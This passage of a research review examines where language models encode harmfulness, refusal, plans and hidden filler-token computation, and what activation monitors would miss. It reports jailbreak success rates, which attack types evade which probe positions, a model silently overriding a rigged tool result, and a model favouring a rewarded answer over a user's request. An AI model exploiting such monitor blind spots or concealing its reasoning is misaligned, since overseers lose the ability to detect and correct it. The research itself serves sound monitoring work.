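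| Model | Kind of attack | Without detaching | With detaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | hand-written prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | request refined by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | hand-written prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | machine-generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | request refined by another model | 56.6% | 16.2% |

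These reductions are large for such a simple method, but they cover only attacks. A developer would also need to know how often the method interrupts harmless replies.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim through training. They fine-tune a model so that a harmful request activates the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction together with the refusal direction at the end of the template, and they impose a similar link on the first 32 reply tokens. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests.

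### Harm and refusal across languages and layers

A model that refuses a request in English will often comply with the same request in a less common language. It may fail to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm but still not refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that writes out its thinking before it answers. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a matched harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

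They computed a harm direction at the input position from harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction at the point in the output where the verdict appears, from replies that refused and replies that complied. In layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the model represents harm in much the same way in all six. The harm and refusal directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer.

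Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions normally have a cosine near zero, so a near-zero cosine shows only that the directions are unrelated. In the steering tests, adding the harm direction in layer 10 during a single pass raised the log-probability of a refusal word by 1.70 at that layer, as read with the logit lens, but the gain had vanished by the output. When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction again at each newly written token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random vector of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

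In this model, then, refusal develops over many output tokens, so the last prompt token can't contain the finished decision. This may be specific to reasoning models, which write a long passage between the prompt and the answer. Kompella and Mahajan repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that model does not write out its thinking, so the findings about generation come from Sarvam-30B alone. Their refusal direction worked for steering in at most one of five cases, whereas the direction that Arditi and colleagues found steered all 13 of their models, and five cases are too few to explain the difference.

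Harmfulness and refusal also look more separate in some layers than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at the end of the template. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and close to orthogonal by layer 27. A probe in a middle layer of that model may therefore pick up a mixture of harmfulness and refusal at either position, and a developer who wants to tell them apart would have to probe a later layer.

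In Sarvam-30B, average harmful and harmless activations were also further apart in English (a distance of 37.4) than in the Indian languages (22 to 25). *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where the refusal direction carried over between languages but harmful and harmless requests separated most clearly in English. A monitor with a threshold set on English text would probably miss more harmful requests in other languages, even if its probe used the right direction.

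### Where behaviour changes and where information is stored

A separate line of work located safety in the first words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with the base models they came from, which had no safety training. They gave both versions a harmful request $x$ followed by a harmful answer $y$, and measured how far their predictions for the next token differed at each reply position $k$. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same:

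$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence was much higher at the first few reply tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

A change of that size can be enough to make a model look safe. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining usually keep declining. Likewise, once a chat model's reply had begun harmfully, the chance that it would continue that way rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening grew longer.

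Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies don't start with a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. Adding examples that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal extended the effect of training to later tokens and made the models harder to attack.

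The measurement compares the outputs of two models, not their activations, so it doesn't show that safety-relevant information is stored at the first reply tokens. Training can change the first word of a reply by altering activations at the last template token, at the boundary tokens that feed it, or at the request itself. Divergence at the fortieth reply token could also be small even if the model clearly represents harmfulness there, because it may not have learned to act on it.

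The probing results point to that second possibility. Leong and colleagues could classify replies as harmful at all of the first 50 positions, well past the point where Qi and colleagues found the largest changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning shows a similar contrast between behaviour and stored information. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first reply tokens. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that such training hardly affected the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction.

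### What a monitor loses by reading only the refusal position

Many probes read only the last token of the prompt, which is poorly suited to detecting harmful requests. At the last template token, harmful requests that the model is about to comply with look like harmless ones, so a monitor there would tend to miss the cases that matter most. It would also raise false alarms on harmless requests that the model is about to refuse. It would mostly be predicting whether the model will refuse, which the developer can observe a moment later.

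The earlier concern about Bajwa and Poesio's probes, which leave out all template tokens, is therefore only partly justified. The probes miss information about the coming reply, and perhaps other things that researchers read from the turn boundary, such as a model's preferences. But they include the last token of the request, where the evidence that models encode harmfulness is strongest.

Adding that token still wouldn't be enough. Chua and colleagues projected three kinds of successful attack onto both directions in layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, and then onto matching directions for the reply.

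| Kind of attack | Harmfulness at the end of the instruction | Refusal at the last template token | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewrites the request in other terms | suppressed | present | strong |
| Hides the request in code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

A monitor that reads only the refusal position would tend to miss the personas, and one that reads only the end of the instruction would tend to miss the rewritten requests. Even a monitor that reads both could not easily distinguish the hidden code from an ordinary request until the model starts to answer. These are typical positions for each group, not detection rates, so a monitor would do somewhat better or worse on individual prompts. The rewritten requests are also hard to explain with a single refusal direction, because the direction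 was active and the models complied anyway.

It makes sense that harmfulness reappears in the reply, because a useful answer to a disguised request has to contain the harmful content, and the model processes that content as it writes. But a monitor that reads the reply can't react until part of the answer exists. Chua and colleagues average over the first 32 reply tokens, so a monitor built the same way would have to hold back those tokens or let the user see them.

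## Probing and intervention studies of plans for later text

A monitor could act sooner if an early activation already contained the model's plan for later text. Researchers have looked for such plans mainly in poems, paragraphs and exam answers, where they know what to search for and can check it against the finished text.

### What counts as a plan

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning for a later word if an activation at an earlier position encodes that word and changing the activation alters the text leading up to the word.

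To apply this, they use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into features, many of which each correspond to a single concept. A feature encodes $y_m$ if the logit lens ranks $y_m$ among its top words. It has the required influence if subtracting it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only at the step just before $y_m$.

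Earlier work often stopped at the first condition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why that is not enough to show planning. If a model writes a sequence such as 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of the coming numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan any of them. Nor is it enough for an activation to cause the later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activation at "Texas" may encode "Austin", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital.

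Hanna and Ameisen therefore also require the representation to cause the model to write a context that suits the planned word, which they call backward planning. This condition is stricter than the one Nainani and colleagues use, because almost any disturbance can change the words in between without making them fit the planned word.

Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on 60 Python tasks it could solve, and labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature at the word "sorted" already encoded the "1" that selects this element, and when the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without giving a sorting rule. In another task, a feature for "sort" appeared at a tab character before the first line of code.

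Their third example is less convincing. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, and they trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find", token 18 of the prompt. In their prompt format, this word appears to come before the name of the number. If so, the feature at "find" cannot be a plan for that formula, even though it met both conditions, because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. The feature may only have made a "2" more likely in whatever text followed.

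### A rhyme at the line break

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". As Nainani and colleagues describe the result, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, so the result meets both conditions.

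*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a written description and the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then translated both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference between these two activations only at the newline.

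Once the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failures. The plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they edited, it may extend over several tokens, or the autoencoder may have reconstructed the activation imperfectly. If the layer was wrong, a developer building a monitor could still probe the newline, but at a different layer. If the plan extends over several tokens, a probe at the newline could miss part of it at any layer.

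A further test favours the first explanation but does not settle the question. The researchers replaced the whole newline activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku autoencoder read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The two tests used different models and autoencoders, so reconstruction errors could also explain the difference. Editing the newline together with the tokens around it would test more directly whether the plan is spread across them.

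The experiment also provides limited evidence about rhyme. "Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the edit overrode the rhyme instead of replacing one plausible rhyme with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added vector may simply promote the word "mouse".

A model can also write the couplet without a plan. When Gemma 2 2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both conditions. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" only at the last step.

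### Rhymes that a probe finds and the model ignores

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested how far the couplet result extends to open models. They compared probes with activation patching in 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

In ordinary text, probes predicted later words less accurately the further ahead those words were. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that uses only word frequency. In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline also clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. The rhyme is therefore available at the newline because of something about the couplet, not because the models carry a readable copy of the next eight words at every position.

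Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use it. They took prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the activations at one position with those from the other prompt. The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the other prompt's word when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at all layers at that position.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the newline |
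|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the newline when writing the second line. In the other models, the second line continued to depend on the last word of the first line, although probes could read the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models too.

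The newline result alone would not prove this, because later tokens can attend directly to the original last word, which can hide a contribution from the newline. The layer-by-layer results help rule out such a hidden contribution. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the last word at a single layer was effective at layers throughout the network, including those where the newline could already have copied the original rhyme. If the models had relied on that copy, they should have kept the original rhyme.

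In Gemma 3 27B, the position that controlled the rhyme moved from the last word of the line to the newline. Replacing the last word's activations changed the rhyme in early layers, but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the newline's activations began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78% from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that carry information between the two positions. Changing only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing the activations at the comma between the last word and the newline had almost no effect, so a monitor that read this comma as a summary of the line would have missed the information the model was using.

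Even this may not be a plan. The heads copy information about a word already in the prompt, and stored information about "fright" would constrain the next rhyme just as well as a plan to write "night". Ma and Rui measured whether the final rhyme changed, but not whether the words before it fit the new rhyme better.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose the words in a line to fit its planned rhyme, using Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy for ordinary rhymes. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. But when they removed the last word and had the steered model complete the line again, the new wording made the new rhyme no more likely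 than the old wording did. The models planned the rhyme in advance but showed little sign of backward planning, which would mean choosing the earlier words to lead up to it.

Their analysis also suggests why Qwen3 does not need a plan at the newline. Partway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound it has to match. A monitor might therefore find the rhyme late in the second line, shortly before the model writes it.

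The same models do plan over very short distances. When Qwen3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active at "is" and lead it to write "an". Removing these features made "an" less likely. Strengthening such features in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions corrected many of those models' mistakes. Larger models planned better, so results on small models may underestimate how much larger ones plan.

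*What's the plan?* (2026) also studied rhymes by steering. According to Ma and Rui, it found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep the relevant information at the last word. Storing it at the newline, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B do, thus looks like one solution that some models learn, so developers cannot assume that their own model uses it.

### Topics at paragraph breaks

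The topic of an upcoming paragraph is closer to what a safety monitor needs than a single rhyme is. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode this topic from the model's activations at the blank line before the paragraph. They define planning as decodability alone, so their results concern only the first of the two conditions.

One method copied Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the paragraph break into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. Another trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that a second model could turn into text. Each method's score is the cosine similarity between text embeddings of its output and of the paragraph Llama had originally written. The copied activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for an empty prompt and 0.82 when the model rewrote the paragraph with the full context. Showing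 the model the first five tokens of the original paragraph scored 0.50, so the break held roughly as much information about the next paragraph as that paragraph's first five tokens.

To find out when this information appears, they repeated the copying at tokens around the break in Gemma 2 9B, using 20 pairs of topics.

| Position of the copied activation | Similarity to the next paragraph |
|---|---|
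| Before the break | 0.12 |
| At the break | 0.48 |
| After the break | 0.65 |

The last figure is unsurprising, since tokens after the break belong to the new paragraph and their activations can encode its words. The jump at the break is more informative. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model is fairly myopic, forming its plan for a paragraph just before writing it.

That may be too strong. In a related test, they told the model at the start to write one paragraph about cleaning a house and another about monster trucks. With a prompt like this, the next topic is in the text all along, and the paragraph break may only be where the model retrieves it. The method also favours this result, because an activation from the middle of a sentence will probably make the model finish that sentence, even if the activation contains information about the next topic.

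A follow-up experiment supports the idea of retrieval. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced individual tokens near the real paragraph boundary with a paragraph break. When the false break came five tokens early, similarity to the next paragraph was already 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the real boundary. The model could evidently produce the next topic before it normally needed to. Results varied widely between texts, and the researchers conclude that inserting a break triggers a plan in some cases but not in general.

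Plans for whole documents were harder to find. A linear map applied at the newline after the prompt recovered at least a loosely related subject in 61% of outlines, but recovered at least minimal detail in only 24%. A monitor reading that position could perhaps detect that a reply will be about chemistry, but not whether its third paragraph will explain how to make a poison.

### How far ahead the information reaches

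Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided choosing a particular word or topic to look for. They trained small models on several tasks and compressed groups of activations into discrete codes. They then measured how much the code $A$ for the prompt reveals about the code $B$ for the state that produces a later token:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

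This quantity, called mutual information, is zero when the two codes are independent. On an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On a task of finding a path through a network of points, it stayed high along the whole path. In the short version of this task, the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

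The planning horizon therefore depends on the task. The prompt's activations also contained more information about a correct path that the model did not take than about a false one. The difference was a factor of 7.6 on short paths but only about 1.5 on long ones in models trained in the standard way. If this carries over to language models in use, a monitor might detect a harmful option that the model considered but did not choose, so a high score would not always mean that harm will follow.

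On ordinary web text, the most recent 16 positions carried the most information about the next token, mostly because of the last position, though earlier blocks also contributed. But mutual information has the same weakness as a probe. The prompt determines which paths are correct, so the prompt's code can predict later states even if the model works out each step only when it gets there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use mutual information to compare tasks and positions, not as a direct measure of planning.

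### Answers before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models offer a more practical test, since they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: by training an attention-pooling probe on the activations so far, by interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and by asking another language model to infer the answer from the text.

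On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed a conclusion. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. For example, when asked what "New World Order" means, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

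The forced answers make this stronger evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the model could already produce the answer. The remaining text also contributed little to accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. But this early answer is not necessarily a plan, since the study did not test whether changing it would change the reasoning.

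Linear probes that read a single token stayed near chance across layers and positions, while probes that pooled over all the text so far succeeded. Boppana and colleagues argue that the model updates its answer at particular tokens, so an arbitrary token is unlikely to hold it. But their single-token probes had to work anywhere in the reasoning, so a reliable signal could still exist at one well-chosen position, such as the end of the prompt on easy questions.

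### From rhymes to harmful intent

A harmful intention is harder to probe for than any of these. A rhyme has a known sound and a multiple-choice answer has four options, so researchers can train a probe on the correct label. An intention to sabotage a program could lead to a deleted check, a misleading comment or a changed number, none of which need contain an obviously harmful word. For hidden goals that produce no single telltale token, Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction for a broader action, such as refusing or making a particular recommendation, and tracing its causes back through the model.

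Decisions about whether to act are closer to intent, but the evidence conflicts about which token positions hold them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether reasoning models would call an external tool, sometimes before the models had written any reasoning. Steering along the decision's direction reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

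*Why2Speak* (2026) reports almost the opposite for a model that decides whether to act or abstain. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, about as well as a text-only baseline (0.63). AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. A monitor at the end of the prompt could have worked for many of the tool calls but would probably have missed this decision. The late signal is also limited evidence of a hidden motive, because by then the activations may contain information copied from the written explanation.

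Two tests on Opus 4.6 involve motives more directly. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model wrote the answer. The researchers infer that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. The inference is reasonable, though they could have missed a plan at another layer. In either case, a monitor that read these descriptions only for the prompt or the start of the reply would have found no reference to deception.

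In the other experiment, a system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Information about the reward was strong at the closing bracket of a tag in the system prompt, and changing it from "reward" to "penalty" at that one token made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence about motives than the couplet, because the edit changed the model's information about the incentive without specifying which number to write. It also locates the relevant information at a formatting token long before the reply. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

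None of these experiments tracks an intention over many turns. A model might store a plan at an early position and attend back to it later. It might also rebuild the plan whenever it needs it, from the instructions, files and replies already in the conversation, much as Qwen3-VL recomputes its place in a list at every comma. In that case, a monitor would find no finished plan at any earlier position and would have to detect the intention when the model rebuilds it. So although newlines and paragraph breaks are sensible places to include in a monitor, a low score there is weak evidence that the model has no harmful plan.

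## Controlled experiments on computation over filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, have no function in the text, unlike newlines or paragraph breaks. This makes them a clean test of whether a model can use a position for work unrelated to the token there. Researchers ask the same questions with and without filler, allow no written reasoning, and compare accuracy. If filler helps, part of the work behind an answer may happen at positions where a reader sees only punctuation.

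### Early failures and a trained success

In the first tests, from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately (cited in Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*). Either transformers could not use filler at all, or those models and tasks were the wrong ones to test. To find out which, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer (four layers, 34 million parameters) on puzzles designed to need the extra tokens.

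One puzzle, 3SUM, lists several short strings of digits and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

$$\exists\, i, j, k \text{ distinct}: \quad x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

For the inputs (0,1), (1,0), (7,3) and (2,7), the answer is yes, because the last three sum to (10,10). A layer of attention relates positions in pairs, so a long list of possible triples is hard for a shallow model to check. Dots help because each one can add up one pair in one layer and check in the next layer whether a third input completes the sum. The answer position then only has to find a dot where the check succeeded.

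With 12 inputs, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, which was close to guessing. Pfau and colleagues then froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, so the activations at the dots contained computation used to solve the puzzle.

The model needed specially designed training data to learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained the sum of each pair instead, which showed the model steps it could compute in parallel over the dots. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. Training on written reasoning in which each step depended on the previous one didn't help either, and in eight of nine runs the model transferred nothing from it to the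 dots. Most human reasoning has that step-by-step form, so ordinary text seemed unlikely to teach a model to use filler.

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) showed that the hidden steps were readable in one small case. It applied the logit lens to a model trained on 3SUM with filler tokens and recovered the missing characters from highly ranked tokens other than the filler.

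Developers can also add a special pause token to the vocabulary and train the model with it. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) explains that training ignores the model's predictions at every pause except the last, so the model can use the earlier pauses for other computation. Goyal and colleagues, who coined the name, found that models trained with pause tokens from pretraining onwards improved on a range of benchmarks, but adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results (as summarised by Brauer and colleagues).

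Filler tokens don't let a model reason through more steps in sequence. At each layer, the computation at a dot can use only the results of earlier layers, and the next token is another dot regardless of those results. In a model with $L$ layers, $T$ dots add about $T \times L$ layer computations, but the longest chain of dependent steps is still $L$ layers long. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so $T$ written tokens can extend the chain to about $(T+1) \times L$ layers. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making each layer wider and written reasoning to adding layers, and presents this as evidence against long reasoning in secret. The argument applies only to fixed filler, because a model that can choose between dots and numbers could pass a little information forward through its choice.

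### Gains without special training

By late 2025, large models could use filler tokens without being trained to (Greenblatt, 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). Greenblatt gave models 907 mostly easy math competition problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems without filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Since both conditions used the same problems, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy was 50% with dots as filler, 51% with placeholder Latin, and 51% with the problem repeated five times.

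A commenter suggested that the model might simply be reacting to the wording of the prompt, which described the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing the description and the filler separately.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
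| Filler, described as distractor tokens | 51.1% |
| No filler, though the prompt says that there will be some | 45.8% |

The description evidently made almost no difference, and the filler itself produced the gain. But the test can't show how, because filler gives the model more positions to compute at and also lengthens the input and changes where attention can go.

Filler didn't help every model. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear benefit on either the arithmetic or the competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46.1% to 53.3% on the competition problems but fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on the arithmetic. Opus 4.5 did worse on arithmetic after counting to 1,000 than after counting to 100. Greenblatt warns that the competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler may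 help only with arithmetic.

### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at the filler positions inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks whose intermediate values they knew in advance and could search for. In one-fact addition, the model computes, for example, the age at which Mozart died plus 93. In two-fact addition, it adds the atomic numbers of two elements. In the letter task, it has to identify a city or an element and then give a letter from its name. In the equations task, it works out a chain of values from numbers in the prompt, so it has no fact to retrieve.

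| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Equations | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18% | 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally on one-fact addition, while scores were about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. Filler before the question gave no benefit, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the question.

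Without filler, the share of attention that the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gave to the question peaked at 15.8% in layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3% or 4% in the same layer, and 100 dots received 18%. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots, so much of the information that the answer position would otherwise collect directly from the question could reach it through the dots. Attention alone is weak evidence of this because of attention sinks.

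With the logit lens, the first number in two-fact addition was easiest to read early in the filler, and the second number later. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. With ten dots, the first number was easiest to read at the word "Filler" and its colon, a label in the prompt that introduces the dots. There, in layer 50, it was the top-ranked number in 78.7% of the sums that DeepSeek V3 got right. A monitor that discarded the label as formatting would have missed the position where that number was clearest.

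When the model got a sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not. For DeepSeek V3, the sum was among the two top-ranked numbers in 21.7% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. The model had evidently retrieved both numbers but failed to add them, which could not be inferred from the visible text of ten dots and a wrong answer.

Filler nearly doubled both models' accuracy on the equations task, even though each value depends on the one before and filler can't add sequential steps. Under the logit lens, the values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position when there was no filler. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. This suggests that the chain was short enough to fit into about 60 layers and that the dots gave the model more positions in which to compute it. When the model wrote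 out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

### Transplanting the filler

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses information stored at the filler dots. They ran the model on pairs of questions with identical filler and copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from the run on one question (the donor) into the run on the other (the target). If those positions held nothing specific to the question, the copying would have no effect.

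In one-fact addition with 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the equations task, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. More often, the transplant changed the target's answer to some other number.

A more detailed experiment tested whether the two numbers in two-fact addition are stored at different positions. The researchers chose pairs of questions that shared one element and differed in the other. They marked a filler position as belonging to a number if, in at least one layer, the logit lens ranked that number first there in more than 15% of examples. Then they transplanted all 53 filler positions, only the marked ones, or only the rest.

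| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | the 12 marked | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | the 16 marked | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first number, transplanting 12 positions recovered 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler. For the second, transplanting 16 positions recovered 85%. The logit lens had found the positions that matter for the first number and had largely done so for the second.

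The 93% figure measures how far the donor's answer rose in the ranking, but that answer seldom reached the top. As with the word "bomb", information could still reach the answer position by a second route, because that position could attend to the target's own question. The filler positions influence the answer, but these results don't show that they determine it.

### One sum through the decoding pipeline

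Someone auditing a model wouldn't know which number to look for, so Brauer and colleagues built a method that starts from the activations alone. For each question $e$, the logit lens gives every token $w$ a probability $P_e^{(l,i)}(w)$ at layer $l$ and filler position $i$. The method subtracts the average of that probability over $N$ questions in the same format, then adds up what remains over the second half of the layers and all filler positions:

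$$S_e(w) = \sum_{l=30}^{60} \sum_{i} \left( P_e^{(l,i)}(w) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e'=1}^{N} P_{e'}^{(l,i)}(w) \right)$$

To save space, the method keeps only the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position. Subtracting the average removes tokens that score highly regardless of the question, such as those from the prompt's format. Another language model, the judge, receives the 50 tokens with the highest totals, but not the question or the answer.

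One list the researchers print evidently comes from a question about boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93). Its first nine entries are below.

| Token | Score | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese character for boron | 37.3 | one of the elements |
| Neptune | 13.5 | start of the thought "neptunium", or its namesake |
| filler | 9.0 | the prompt's format |
| 93 | 8.7 | neptunium's atomic number |
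| Chinese for "number five" | 7.0 | boron's atomic number |
| 5 | 6.1 | boron's atomic number |
| Np | 4.8 | symbol for neptunium |
| Californ | 4.4 | californium, element 98 |
| uranium | 4.0 | neptunium's neighbour, element 92 |

The two highest-scoring numerals are 93 and 5, so identifying this sum doesn't require a judge. Californium is informative because its atomic number is the answer, 98, and the question presumably never mentioned it. Each combination of layer and position can add at most 1 to a score, so boron must have appeared in at least 38 combinations. The word "filler" ranks third, so subtracting the average doesn't remove everything.

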